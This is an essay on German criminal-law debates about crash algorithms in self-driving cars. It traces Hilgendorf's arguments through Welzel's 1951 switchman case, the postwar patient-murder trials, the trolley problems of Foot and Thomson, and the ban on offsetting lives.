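# Eric Hilgendorf on Hans Welzel's switchman case and the German legal history of trolley problems

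## Hilgendorf's question and the German law of necessity

A crash algorithm is the part of a self-driving car's software that determines how the car behaves when it can no longer avoid a collision. Engineers write it before any accident happens, so they have to decide in advance whom the car should hit if every remaining path has a person on it. In *Autonomes Fahren im Dilemma* (2017), the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf gives the example of a car with an automatic collision-avoidance system that comes upon the scene of an accident. Three badly injured people, A, B and C, lie unconscious in the road. A fourth, D, has dragged himself to the verge and is clinging to a post. The car is going too fast to stop, and no manoeuvre would spare all four. Hilgendorf asks which way the on-board computer should steer.

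As von Ungern-Sternberg points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019), automated driving makes it possible for the first time to decide the course of such an accident beforehand. Hilgendorf claims, however, that the underlying legal problem is old. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since antiquity about emergencies in which some people can live only if others die, and he thinks they have never reached a final answer. The German debate includes an example that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951, in which a railway switchman diverts a runaway freight car from a full passenger train onto a few workers.

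Hilgendorf studied philosophy and history as well as law. According to the University of Würzburg staff page *Leiter der Forschungsstelle*, he has held a chair of criminal law there since 2001 and founded the university's research centre on robot law, RobotRecht, in 2010. He also chaired the working group on "situations involving unavoidable harm" in the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Germany's federal transport minister appointed the commission in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court.

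### Three steps, and two places for an emergency

German lawyers test every alleged offence in three steps, in a fixed order. They first ask whether the conduct fits the statutory definition of an offence (*Tatbestandsmäßigkeit*). For example, intentionally driving into a pedestrian and killing him fits the definition of homicide. They then ask whether the conduct was wrongful (*Rechtswidrigkeit*). Conduct that fits the definition is normally unlawful, but a special ground such as self-defence can make it lawful. Finally, they turn from the act to the person and ask whether he deserves blame for the unlawful thing he did (*Schuld*, or culpability).

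A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but frees the person from blame and punishment. Excuses also differ from cases where a precondition of blame is missing altogether, as with a child under 14. The excused person could have been blamed, but as Hefendehl explains in *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, a set of Freiburg lecture notes, the excuse lowers both the wrong and the guilt so far that what remains no longer seems to merit punishment. The accused goes free whether the act is justified or excused, but the difference matters to the victim.

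German criminal law deals with emergencies at both levels. Section 34 of the Criminal Code sets out justifying necessity. In the official English translation, Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*, it covers anyone who harms one interest to avert a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest, when they cannot avert the danger in any other way. The act is lawful if "the protected interest substantially outweighs the one interfered with" and the act is an adequate means to the end. The weighing covers both the kind of interest at stake and the degree of danger to it. Most of the German argument about crash algorithms is about the words "substantially outweighs". Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, remarks that authors give the section's other conditions, such as the present danger, little or no attention.

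In an easy case under section 34, a railway official sees a train running towards people on the line and throws a switch, knowing that a flock of sheep is standing on the other track. He intentionally destroys somebody's property, so his conduct fits the definition of an offence. But he acts lawfully, because the danger is present, he has no other way to avert it, and human lives substantially outweigh sheep. Hilgendorf applies the same reasoning to cars. A car heading for injured people must swerve even if it wrecks a post or a parked vehicle, whatever the price of the wreckage, because persons always rank above things. Among things, he would allow a finer ranking than price, and he mentions animals and Michelangelo's *Pietà*. The cases are harder when a person's life stands against another person's bodily integrity or life.

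Section 35 covers excusing necessity and is structured much like section 34. Unlike section 34, it does not involve weighing interests, according to Universität Trier's teaching handout *Übersicht entschuldigender Notstand, § 35 StGB*. The legislature limited the excuse to dangers to the life, limb or liberty of the person who acts, a relative or someone close. The excuse fails if the person who acts could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because he caused it himself or has a special duty to face it, as a soldier may. It rests on the idea that someone under such extraordinary pressure cannot be expected to obey the law, according to Kunovic, Wache and Degen (2025) in *Übersicht*, another handout.

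The standard illustration is the Plank of Carneades, which tradition credits to the Greek philosopher Carneades of Cyrene and Cicero discusses in *De officiis*. Two men are in the sea after a shipwreck, and the only plank will carry one. One man takes it from the other, who drowns. The survivor's act meets the definition of homicide. Section 34 does not justify this, since his life does not outweigh the other man's, let alone substantially, so he acted unlawfully. But section 35 excuses him because he was in present danger of death and had no other way out. He goes unpunished, like the official who ran down the sheep, but a court would describe his act differently, as unlawful but excused.

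Welzel's example dates from 1951, before sections 34 and 35 existed. At that time, the Civil Code permitted some interference with property in an emergency, and in 1927 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, had accepted an unwritten justification for abortions that saved the mother's life or health. Filgut, in *Der Nötigungsnotstand als Rechtfertigungsgrund*, also describes a rule from the code of 1871 for people whom others had forced into a crime by violence or threats. It applied until 1975, and the reformers who introduced sections 34 and 35 did not replace it with another special rule.

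Sections 34 and 35 leave a gap when someone kills a few strangers to save many others, with no danger to himself or anyone close to him. Section 34 does not apply because lives are at stake on both sides, and section 35 does not apply because the people he rescues are strangers. Most German scholars would still not punish him. They rely on an unwritten excuse, called supra-legal because no statute contains it, which Hefendehl lists alongside section 35. Hilgendorf gives a psychological reason for it: the more innocent people are going to die, the stronger the pressure on the decision-maker to save the greater number, and criminal law can make allowance for that pressure without approving of the result. The conditions of this excuse remain largely unclear. Lawyers argued over it in the postwar trials about the murder of psychiatric patients, where the defendants said that they had given up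 some patients to save the rest.

### What the victim has to put up with

Section 32 of the Code permits whatever defence is necessary against "a present unlawful attack". The owner of the sheep may not fight the official for the switch and has to tolerate the loss, because the official is acting lawfully. The man on the plank, however, may resist anyone who tries to take it from him, because the attacker has at most an excuse, which does not make the attack lawful.

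His right to resist has limits. TU Dresden's *Rechtfertigungsgründe Übersicht*, an overview for students, lists attacks by people who act without culpability among the cases where self-defence is restricted or excluded, and expressly mentions section 35 situations. The man on the plank must therefore show a desperate fellow castaway more consideration than he would a robber, but the law does not require him to let go.

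Hilgendorf applies this even to an extreme case, in which the captain of a crashing airliner brings it down where only a few people live to spare a crowded district. He writes that those few keep their right of defence and could shoot the aircraft down. The example shows how much he thinks depends on calling the killing unlawful, even when the captain has made the best choice available.

The distinction between justification and excuse also matters for helpers. Sections 26 and 27 punish anyone who induces or assists another person's intentional unlawful act, and under section 29 each participant's penalty depends on his own guilt. A colleague who helps the railway official switch the track toward the sheep commits no offence, because the official's act is lawful. But if a bystander in a lifeboat helps one castaway, a stranger to him, force the other off the plank, he has assisted an unlawful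 act. The castaway's excuse does not cover the bystander, who would need his own.

### The ban on offsetting lives

The victim's position helps explain why German lawyers resist justifying the death of one person by the rescue of several. If steering into D were justified, D would have a legal duty to stand still and be killed for the benefit of A, B and C. Hilgendorf cites the commentator Volker Erb, who speaks of an absolute limit to the duty to sacrifice oneself and extends that limit to grave injuries.

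The ban on offsetting lives (*Verrechnungsverbot*) expresses this refusal. Under it, one life may not be set off against others, however many they are. Hilgendorf describes this as the overwhelming view of German courts and scholars, and he shares it. He writes that neither a hundred lives nor a hundred thousand make up for one. The ban is usually based on human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, places at the head of the legal order. The Federal Constitutional Court relied mainly on dignity in 2006, when it refused to let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board.

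According to Hilgendorf, this was a deliberate choice after 1945, made in response to the crimes of a regime that had told people they were nothing and their nation was everything. The Herrenchiemsee convention, which prepared a draft of the constitution, wanted it to open by saying that the state exists for the sake of man, and not man for the sake of the state. Hilgendorf accepts that the principle has a local history, but argues that an idea's origin does not settle how widely it is valid, and that European humanists have put this one forward as universal since at least the Enlightenment. This is a weak answer for readers in other countries, because claiming that a principle is universal does not make it so. Within German law he hardly needs a better one, because Article 1 is binding there regardless of its origin.

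Lawyers often confuse two versions of the ban. The first forbids any comparison when lives stand on both sides. The second permits the comparison but fixes its outcome, so that the lives on one side, however numerous, never yield a surplus over the life on the other. Hilgendorf adopts this "no surplus" version. He applies the full section 34 test to the three injured people and D, and finds that three lives do not substantially outweigh one, because each is of the highest value. He notes that, strictly speaking, this rules out a particular result of the weighing, not the weighing itself.

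Hilgendorf criticizes the saying that human life cannot be quantified. Taken literally, it is false, since anyone can count the people in a room. Its defenders must mean that nobody is allowed to count when deaths are at stake, and that prohibition needs an argument. He quotes with approval a remark from a leading commentary on the Code that lawyers often stress these principles but seldom examine them.

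Steering into D is unlawful under section 34 on either version. The choice between them matters a great deal when every available option is unlawful, as when a car must kill somebody whichever way it turns. If weighing were banned, there would be no legal basis for preferring one death to three. Under the "no surplus" version, the numbers cannot justify anyone's death but may still matter in other ways, as they already do in sentencing. Section 46 lets the court consider the consequences of the offence, and Hilgendorf thinks the number of dead should affect the penalty.

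Hilgendorf's wording is a little ambiguous here. He writes that three lives "count" for no more than one in the balance, but four pages later he insists that the law cannot treat the two additional deaths as negligible. The statements are consistent only if the refusal to count lives is confined to section 34, where the issue is whether D must give up his life for the others, and does not apply to how serious a wrong each killing would be.

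## Welzel's 1951 switchman case and the trials over murdered patients

Hans Welzel published the switchman case in 1951 in "Zum Notstandsproblem", an article about necessity in volume 63 of the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft*, a German criminal law journal. A freight car breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races down towards a small station, where a passenger train is standing. If the car stays on its track, it will hit the train and kill many people. A railway official sees this coming and throws the switch at the last minute. The car runs onto the only siding and kills three of the workers unloading another freight car there, as the official had foreseen.

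Most readers today know the case only through later authors, who do not all give the same text. The facts above follow Wörner, who quotes most of the German passage in *Der Weichensteller 4.0*. Morandín-Ahuerma (2020), in *Trolleyology*, attributes a different passage to Welzel, in which a wrongly set switch puts a whole freight train on the wrong track and a group of track workers dies. That passage ends with the question of how to judge the switchman's criminal liability, and it reads like a summary for students. Reichel, in *Von der Unmöglichkeit rechtskonformen Verhaltens*, tells the story with a tram, five workers and a single man on the other track, details that come from the English-language philosophers.

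The official in Welzel's case foresees the workers' deaths, so he kills intentionally. There is only one siding, so he has no milder way to avert the danger. The workers are not attacking anybody, which rules out self-defence. Wörner therefore concludes that he commits three homicides, neither justified under section 34 nor excused under section 35, even with fifty passengers on the train.

Welzel held that the official acts unlawfully but is not culpable, and most German scholars now reach the same result through the supra-legal excuse. Wörner sees a weakness in this excuse because it extends section 35 by analogy. Although the analogy favours the accused, it undercuts the legislature's decision to excuse only people who save themselves or someone close to them. She also adopts a limit from section 35, under which nobody can claim the excuse if he was at fault in causing the danger. This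 limit does not rule out the excuse for Welzel's official, because the car broke loose on its own. In the version with the wrongly set switch, whether he could claim the excuse would depend on who had set it.

### The doctors' defence

In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi regime murdered psychiatric patients in six killing centres equipped with gas chambers. Hospitals, nursing homes and sanatoria had to report on their patients. After the war, prosecutors charged cooperating doctors with aiding and abetting murder. Some answered that they had given up a few patients to prevent the killing of everyone in their institution.

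In many cases this turned out to be a lie, whereas the theoretical debate is about a doctor who tells the truth. But sometimes the judges could not rule out that a doctor had faced a real conflict, and they then had to decide its legal consequences.

In two judgments of 5 March and 23 July 1949, the first reported as OGHSt 1, 321, the Supreme Court for the British Zone relied on a personal ground for exemption from punishment (*persönlicher Strafausschließungsgrund*). This ground lies outside the three steps of the ordinary test. Someone who benefits from it has committed an offence, unlawfully and with guilt, but a reason that concerns him personally exempts him from punishment. The present Code grants this kind of exemption to a person who shields a relative from prosecution. The Federal Court of Justice, which became the highest criminal court in 1950, dealt with the doctors' conflict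 in a judgment of 28 November 1952 (NJW 1953, 513). It did not grant the exemption in that judgment and has not done so since.

Scholars have argued over whether to justify such a doctor, excuse him or merely exempt him from punishment. If he was justified, he acted lawfully when he put a patient's name on a list. The patient would have had no right to defend himself, and an orderly who helped would have assisted a lawful act. An excuse and an exemption both avoid these consequences, but an exemption still leaves the doctor guilty. If a court believes that he faced the conflict he described and chose the course that saved the most patients, it is hard to see why it should still blame him. This seems the best reason to prefer Welzel's excuse. The exemption may have appealed to judges in 1949 because it let them spare an individual without declaring his part in the murders blameless.

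The judgments of 1949 exempted the doctors from punishment but did not excuse them, so they do not support Wörner's claim that courts as well as scholars accept the supra-legal excuse.

Franzke (2018), in a review of *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, states that the original switchman case was meant to illustrate the dilemma of the Nazi "euthanasia" doctors. The review makes this claim only in passing and misprints the volume of Welzel's article as 61. The claim is still plausible, because Welzel had published a comment on the March judgment in 1949, two years before the switchman case appeared.

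A railway accident has advantages as an illustration because the official has no reason to lie, is not serving a murderous state, and knows exactly what each choice will do. But it differs from the doctor's case in an important way, because the workers on the siding were in no danger until the official threw the switch. The patients in an institution were a community of danger, since on the doctor's account all of them, including those he gave up, would have died if he had refused to cooperate.

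In this respect the official does more to his victims than the truthful doctor did. Anyone who excuses the official therefore has some reason to excuse the doctor too, which suits Welzel's purpose. Condemning the official gives less reason to condemn the doctor, because the objection to diverting the train may depend on the workers having been safe until then.

Some scholars, including the commentator Volker Erb, would go further and justify killing people who have no chance of survival anyway, if this saves others. That exception fits the passengers of a hijacked airliner better than it fits the patients. The doctor could have kept back any one of the patients, so his own selection determined which of them had no chance.

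### Why the diversion is unlawful

German lawyers give three main reasons for holding that the official acts unlawfully. All lives have equal rank, so the passengers' greater number does not count in their favour. Killing is a graver wrong than failing to rescue. And the workers, who are safe on the siding, hold a secured position, while the passengers have only a hope that somebody will save them. All three reasons support the same conclusion in Welzel's case, but they are not equally strong, and the equal rank of lives is not enough to establish it without the others.

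Equal rank explains why fifty passengers do not outweigh three workers, but not why the workers should have the better claim. If lives do not add up, neither group has the stronger claim, whichever way the car is heading. The workers prevail only because section 34 places the burden of justification on the person who intervenes. According to Wörner, a person may actively interfere with someone else's interests only if the interest he saves substantially outweighs them, and otherwise he must refrain. One still needs a reason for treating the movement of the switch as the interference that requires justification, when leaving it alone will also cost lives.

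The difference between killing and failing to rescue supplies that reason. The official kills the workers if he throws the switch, and he fails to save the passengers if he does not. This would nearly settle the matter for a passer-by, who has only the general duty to give reasonable help in an accident and faces at most a year in prison for neglecting it. But Reichel points out that the official's job makes him a guarantor, a person with a special legal duty to prevent the harm in question. A guarantor who stands by while people die can be guilty of homicide by omission, for which Reichel gives a sentencing range of five to fifteen years.

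Reichel and Wörner agree that the official may nevertheless leave the switch alone, but for different reasons. Reichel relies on the doctrine of colliding duties, which protects someone who has two duties to act and can fulfil only one, such as a lifeguard with two drowning swimmers in the textbook example. This does not fit the official, who has one duty to act and one duty not to kill. Wörner's explanation is better. She argues that even a guarantor cannot reasonably be required to save people by sacrificing workers who have nothing to do with the danger. On her view, the official may lawfully let the car run on, even when able to foresee how many passengers will die.

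This depends on ranking the prohibition on killing above the duty to help, and somebody who would throw the switch disputes that ranking. The ranking is easy to accept when saving one person means killing another, but much harder when saving a full train means killing three workers. German law applies it in the same way to both cases.

The workers' secured position is the reason most closely tied to Welzel's facts. The runaway car was not going to reach them. The passengers were in its path through bad luck, and the official can help them only by passing it on to somebody else. One may object that the workers were safe only because of how the switch happened to be set. If it had been set for the siding, the passengers would have had the secured position. It seems odd that a person's right not to be killed should depend on this.

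One reasonable reply is that bad luck is always arbitrary, and a rule against shifting it at least stops other people from deciding who should bear it. But this reply only works if the danger already threatens someone in particular. That was true in Welzel's station, but in the hospitals no patient was safe, so the idea of a secured position gives no reason to condemn the truthful doctor. Lawyers who call his conduct unlawful have to rely on the equal rank of lives and on his active part in the killing.

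Lawyers also support the result with an example from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and distributing his organs. If saving more lives could justify killing, the law would apparently have to allow this. The example is effective against anyone who considers only the number of lives, but less so against someone who would divert the freight car and still spare the healthy person. The surgeon needs his victim's body, whereas the official doesn't need the workers, since the passengers would also have survived if the siding had been empty. None of the three German reasons depends on this difference, but it became central for the philosophers.

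### Earlier switchmen and later trolleys

Welzel was not the first to use a railway switch in this way. *Der Strafrechtliche Notstand* (Mintschew 1914), a doctoral thesis by a Bulgarian student at Neuchâtel, describes a switchman who lets a train crush one person because it would otherwise collide with an oncoming train. Mintschew was looking for features common to all emergencies, and he discusses the switchman alongside the Plank of Carneades and a man who throws somebody else's meat to a vicious dog to save himself. The example is useful to Mintschew because the switchman has no interest of his own at stake. He classes such cases as conflicts between duties owed to different people. His wording leaves open whether the switchman moves the switch or leaves it where it is, which later lawyers would have had to ask.

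A year later the jurist Josef Kohler replaced the train with a car. A motorist can no longer stop in time but can still steer. There are people ahead of him and on both sides, and none can get out of the way. Kohler asked whether the law could punish the motorist for killing A when B or C would have died if he had not turned the wheel, and he answered "certainly not". A different author with almost the same name, Köhler, followed in 1926.

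Karl Engisch came closer to Welzel's case in his 1930 postdoctoral thesis on intention and negligence. In the passage that Morandín-Ahuerma quotes, a switchman wants to prevent a collision that will in all probability kill a great many people. He diverts the train to where it also puts lives at risk, but far fewer than if he had not intervened. Welzel removed the uncertainty about whether the diversion would kill anyone. His official knows that the workers will die, so no one can suggest that he hoped they would survive.

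At least two switchman cases predate Engisch, whom Morandín-Ahuerma treats as the first source of the trolley dilemma. Mintschew's is sixteen years older, and in 1905 the American philosopher Frank Chapman Sharp had already given students in Wisconsin a questionnaire about a switchman whose own child was on the other track. Morandín-Ahuerma's observation that neither Thomson nor the British philosopher Philippa Foot referred to Engisch or Welzel is better supported. Franzke's statement that Welzel's case became popular in English as the trolley problem is right about the resemblance, but there is no sign that the philosophers took the case from Welzel.

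Foot introduced her tram in a 1967 article on abortion. The driver of a runaway tram has to choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. Foot wanted to know why people readily say that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of executing the innocent man, when both choices exchange one life for five. She considered the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes between foreseeing a death and aiming at it, but preferred the explanation that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so he has only duties not to harm and should kill as few people as possible, whereas the judge would have to kill one man in order to help the hostages.

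Thomson took up the example in 1976 and changed it in 1985. In her later version, the driver has fainted after the brakes failed, and a person strolling beside the track can throw a switch. If this bystander does nothing, he fails to rescue the five but does not kill them, so on Foot's theory he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was still permitted to turn the trolley, and that this was a problem for Foot's explanation. In another of her cases, the only way to save the five is to push a fat man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and hardly anyone thinks this is permissible. She proposed that it matters whether one deflects a threat by acting on the threat itself or on a person. In 2008 she changed her mind and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

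Welzel's official is much closer to this bystander than to Foot's driver. He is outside the vehicle, did not set it in motion, and kills nobody if he leaves the switch alone. Unlike the bystander, who is out for a walk, the official has a duty to keep the railway safe, which makes him a guarantor. But even a guarantor's failure to act is a failure to rescue. Kohler's motorist is a predecessor of Foot's driver, since he is at the wheel and has people in front of him whichever way he turns.

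The difference affects which cases the German reasoning can settle. Foot ranks duties in nearly the same way as the German lawyers, who place prohibitions above duties to help, and both rankings imply that the official should leave the switch alone. Thomson's original judgement about the bystander therefore challenges the lawyers as much as it challenged Foot. If Foot is right that the driver kills on either track, the ranking does not help him choose, because neither of his options is only a failure to rescue.

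Kohler and Welzel wanted to know whether to punish a particular person after the event. Welzel could answer that the official is not culpable without conceding that he was allowed to throw the switch. The philosophers Foot and Thomson, by contrast, largely took the moral verdicts for granted and looked for a principle to explain why they differ between such similar cases. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving overlooked this difference when it called Welzel's example the trolley problem.

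Reichel reports an international survey of about 70,000 people in which some 82 per cent of German respondents said they would sacrifice one person at the switch to save five, compared with 58 per cent in China. Only about half were willing to push the man off the bridge. Thomson's problem was to explain this kind of gap. German criminal law treats both acts as unlawful, so it contains no such gap, but its position on the switch differs from what most German respondents said they would do.

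## How Hilgendorf connects the old cases to crash algorithms

Hilgendorf wrote about emergencies of this kind long before he wrote about cars. In 2005 he published an essay on "tragic cases" and necessity in criminal law. In *Autonomes Fahren im Dilemma*, he cites that essay for the Plank of Carneades, which he lists alongside castaways on the high seas, the murder of psychiatric patients under the Nazis, the switchman case and the trolley problem. He adds the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners and, in a footnote, Ferdinand von Schirach's courtroom play *Terror*.

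Hilgendorf uses this list to argue that the literature on the old cases, which is too large for even specialists to survey, can help with crash algorithms. The question of whom an algorithm should spare resembles those cases. Philosophers and lawyers have never settled them, and he denies that the 2006 judgment did. He thinks it would be equally wrong to dismiss the problem as insoluble or irrelevant in practice.

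The debate has no final answer, but Hilgendorf considers some points settled. He accepts the ban on offsetting lives, and therefore accepts that killing one innocent person to save several is unlawful. The ban does not determine how to choose when every possible course kills somebody. On that question, the older literature offers distinctions, for example between victims who were all in danger from the start and victims who were safe.

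### The cases on the list

The works Hilgendorf cites on castaways are about sailors who killed and ate a companion to survive. In 1821, survivors of the American whaleship *Essex* drew lots in an open boat, and one of them shot the loser, Owen Coffin. In 1884, two men from an English yacht killed their cabin boy without drawing lots, and a court convicted both of murder.

These people killed to save themselves, like the man on the plank. The doctor, the switchman and the programmer are in no danger and choose between strangers, so section 35 does not cover them. The later cases on the list are therefore the closest predecessors of the crash algorithm. Hilgendorf limits the resemblance, claiming it "at any rate" for decisions that set life against life, the one feature all the cases share.

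Some of the cases really happened and others were invented. In *The Dilemma of Autonomous Driving* (2018), the English version of his chapter, Hilgendorf introduces them all as hypothetical situations from the ethics literature, which is wrong for the case of the murdered patients because those murders really happened.

Hilgendorf is also careless with the two railway cases. In his footnote on Welzel, a freight car rolls towards five track workers, and the switchman can save them only by diverting it onto a siding where one person is standing. Welzel's own example has a passenger train on the main track and three victims on the siding. Hilgendorf may have been describing the type of case, since he says only that the problem "goes back to" Welzel and has many variants, but the numbers five and one are Foot's. He also writes that Foot discussed the switchman problem in 1967, although her example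 has a tram driver and no switchman. Schuster, a Würzburg colleague who contributed *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* to the same 2017 volume, is more careful and notes that there is no record of whether Foot knew Welzel's example.

It matters whether the example has a driver, who kills somebody on either track, or a switchman, who can leave the switch alone, but the numbers hardly matter. Hilgendorf argues that a car which drives straight on into people actively kills them. He points out that a marksman could usually have aimed to one side, yet nobody would call his shot an omission to miss. On this view, the car is more like Foot's driver or Kohler's motorist than Welzel's official. Hilgendorf's list leaves out the motorist, though it does mention an earlier switchman than Welzel's, from Köhler's 1926 book on necessity.

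Hilgendorf makes a more serious mistake when he writes that the supra-legal excuse was the basis of the patient-murder trials. In *The Dilemma of Autonomous Driving* he says only that defendants pleaded such a necessity, which is closer to the truth. The judgments he cites granted at most a personal exemption from punishment, as Schuster correctly notes, and acquittal was not the rule. They therefore give no direct support to the excuse he would grant to people facing tragic choices.

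### The 2006 judgment and *Terror*

The Aviation Security Act had allowed the armed forces to shoot down an airliner that hijackers were about to use as a weapon, for instance by crashing it into a city centre. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this violated the human dignity of the innocent passengers, even if the aim was to save other people's lives. The Ethics Commission summarises the court's reasoning as being that the state would degrade the passengers to mere instruments.

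Hilgendorf says that the judgment leaves many questions open, particularly in criminal law. The court had to decide what a statute may authorise, not whether a pilot who fires without authority deserves punishment, though Hilgendorf thinks it hinted at an excuse for such a pilot. The judgment also gives little guidance for cases in which every option kills someone. The state could avoid killing anyone itself by not shooting, but a car that can neither stop nor avoid everyone has no such option.

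Lando Kirchmair, a lawyer at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, points out another difference in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Shooting down an airliner means deliberately killing the people on board, whereas a car's manoeuvre usually changes the probability of a collision and of serious injury. Kirchmair therefore finds the airliner case of little help. His criticism is fair for real traffic, but it has less force against Hilgendorf's starting example, in which Hilgendorf assumes that whoever the car hits will almost certainly die.

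In von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015), a fighter pilot is on trial for shooting down a hijacked airliner that was heading for a full stadium, and the audience decides the verdict. After a film version was shown on television on 17 October 2016, about 86 per cent of the viewers who voted chose acquittal, according to press reports that Hilgendorf cites. He sees the play as a literary treatment of the supra-legal excuse, though he does not find all of its legal explanations convincing.

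The vote is weak evidence of what viewers think about the ban on offsetting lives. They could only choose between conviction and acquittal, and an acquittal could rest on an excuse as well as a justification. Viewers who voted to acquit contradicted the ban only if they thought killing the passengers was lawful, and they may simply not have wanted to punish the pilot.

### What algorithms change

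Hilgendorf does see something new in self-driving cars, because engineers have to break the few seconds before a crash into separate steps and write rules for them. A human driver usually has no time in those seconds to take in the situation and make a conscious choice. Hilgendorf thinks this is one reason lawyers and ethicists had hardly analysed such collisions. He calls the new demand on engineers a compulsion to spell things out (*Explikationszwang*), and expects it wherever algorithms take over human decisions, not only in crashes.

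Hilgendorf argues that as people gain control over what happens in a collision, they become morally and legally responsible for it. He defines responsibility as a relation in which a person answers for an event under a rule, so the car cannot be responsible. In his view, people remain responsible if they leave out collision-avoidance systems, switch them off for certain kinds of collision or let the computer choose at random, because someone has decided on each of these arrangements too. An authority that refuses to approve the systems also has to answer for its refusal. Now that engineers can build these systems, he sees no way to return to the innocence of the time before them.

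This argument is convincing, but it makes the excuse in the old solution useless for programmers. The official at the switch and the doctor in the hospital may deserve an excuse because they had to choose under extreme pressure, whereas a programmer makes decisions months or years before any accident. Schuster, following the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden, observes that programmers, developers and managers are in no acute distress when they act. He warns that they could face punishment for homicide, and that the car industry will hardly want to rely on an excuse.

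Schuster goes further and calls the crash problem "completely new". He keeps the principle that all lives rank equally, but argues that the other two reasons for condemning Welzel's official do not apply to the programmer. The first is that the workers on the siding held a secured position. When an engineer writes the software, nobody can tell whether a given person will be the lone pedestrian whom the car hits or a member of the group that it spares. The second is that the official could leave the switch alone. The programmer has to act, because an instruction to brake without steering is as much an act as an instruction to swerve.

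Schuster and Hilgendorf disagree less than it seems. Both accept the ban, doubt that a human driver's reflexes can serve as a model, and regard driving straight on as an act. But Schuster has found a weakness in the argument from continuity. The equal rank of lives is not enough on its own to condemn the official, so a lawyer who applies Welzel's result to software has to show that at least one of the other two reasons still holds.

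### The postwar origin of the ban

Hilgendorf explains the ban on offsetting lives as a reaction to dictatorship, Stalinist as well as National Socialist. He contrasts a legal order centred on the individual with a theocracy, in which a deity's will prevails even if it causes terrible suffering, and with a totalitarian dictatorship, which suppresses individual rights in the name of the state or the community. He argues that if the law allowed people to offset one life against others, the individual would no longer be secure at the centre of the legal order.

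The dates support him and suggest an even closer connection than he draws. The earliest judgment he cites for the ban is the one about the murdered patients, from March 1949. The Basic Law came into force that May. German judges were therefore applying the idea to the Nazi murders before the constitution gave it its present basis.

The crimes do less to explain what the ban forbids. The regime murdered psychiatric patients because it regarded their lives as worthless, not to save a greater number of other people. The most direct response to that is a rule against ranking lives by their quality. A rule against counting lives needs a further argument, and Hilgendorf's is that anyone who sacrifices a person for the many treats that person as existing for the sake of the community, as the dictatorships did.

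That argument is reasonable, but the patient-murder trials show that it was open to dispute. If a doctor was telling the truth when he said he had given up some patients to save the rest, he had counted lives to frustrate the murders. Someone could detest the regime's crimes and still think the doctor had acted lawfully. Hilgendorf notes that in 1950 a lawyer named Klefisch still thought a justification was possible, although few others did.

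Hilgendorf traces the idea of human dignity from Greek and Roman antiquity through the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola to the Enlightenment. He means to reply that a local origin does not make the ban a merely local rule. But in the English version he writes that the idea's particular history does not make it "necessarily correct or valid", which concedes the objection he wants to answer.

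This matters in practice because manufacturers sell the same cars in many countries. Kirchmair asks whether Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 could be a model for the rest of Europe and the United States. He doubts that German history, the Kantian tradition and the constitutional guarantee of dignity have the same weight elsewhere. He thinks Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, does not prohibit programming that saves the greater number. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger reads the article differently and rejects such programming for Austria, though other Austrian lawyers disagree. Hilgendorf can cite her as evidence that the ban has supporters abroad, but they have to defend it under their own law.

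### One driver afterwards, every car beforehand

Kirchmair also objects to the way people use the criminal lawyers' cases. Kohler and Welzel judged one individual after the event, whereas regulators of self-driving cars decide beforehand and for all of society. Even if the motorist and the railway official both go free, that does not mean cars should do what they did.

This is right about excuses. The law excuses a person because of the terrible position they were in, and nobody should program a car to do something merely because a desperate person would escape punishment for it. But Kirchmair leaves out Welzel's other conclusion, that diverting the freight car was unlawful. That is a rule about what people may do, and it applies before anyone touches the switch. Hilgendorf also asks in his footnote whether the switchman *may* redirect the car.

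Hilgendorf carries this unlawfulness over to the cars. He treats the manufacturer's liability separately from the collision and decides it on other grounds. For the collision itself, he proposes to start with the victim's constitutional right to life. A pedestrian has that right whether a frightened driver or software steers the car at him, so this part of the argument does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

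The difference in timing causes Hilgendorf more trouble over the victims' identity. Welzel's official could see which workers he was going to kill, while an engineer knows only that someone will probably die. In a footnote, Hilgendorf uses this difference to deny that manufacturers and programmers intend to injure anyone, but he does not consider whether it might also affect the lawfulness of the program.

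The Ethics Commission did consider this point, and used it to distinguish programming from both the airliner and the switchman. It suggested that software which minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduces every road user's risk equally. Before anyone could identify the eventual victims, such software would have been in their interest too. The commission compared it with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can name in advance. It still refused to conclude that lives may be offset against each other in an emergency. Kirchmair finds the passage confusing, with some reason, because the commission does not explain why an argument that supports the program should fail in the emergency the program was written for.

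Kirchmair's complaint about the name of Welzel's case needs a correction, because the wording he criticizes comes from the official English translation of the commission's report. He quotes the commission as saying that these dilemmas are "familiar in a legal context as the 'trolley problem'", and objects that this confuses Welzel with the philosophers. In the German original, *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), published by the federal transport ministry (BMVI), the same sentence has "Weichensteller-Fall", the switchman case, with a reference to Welzel. However, the next page of the German text does use the two names interchangeably, referring to "switchman cases" and then, in the following sentence, to "trolley cases", as if the two were the same.

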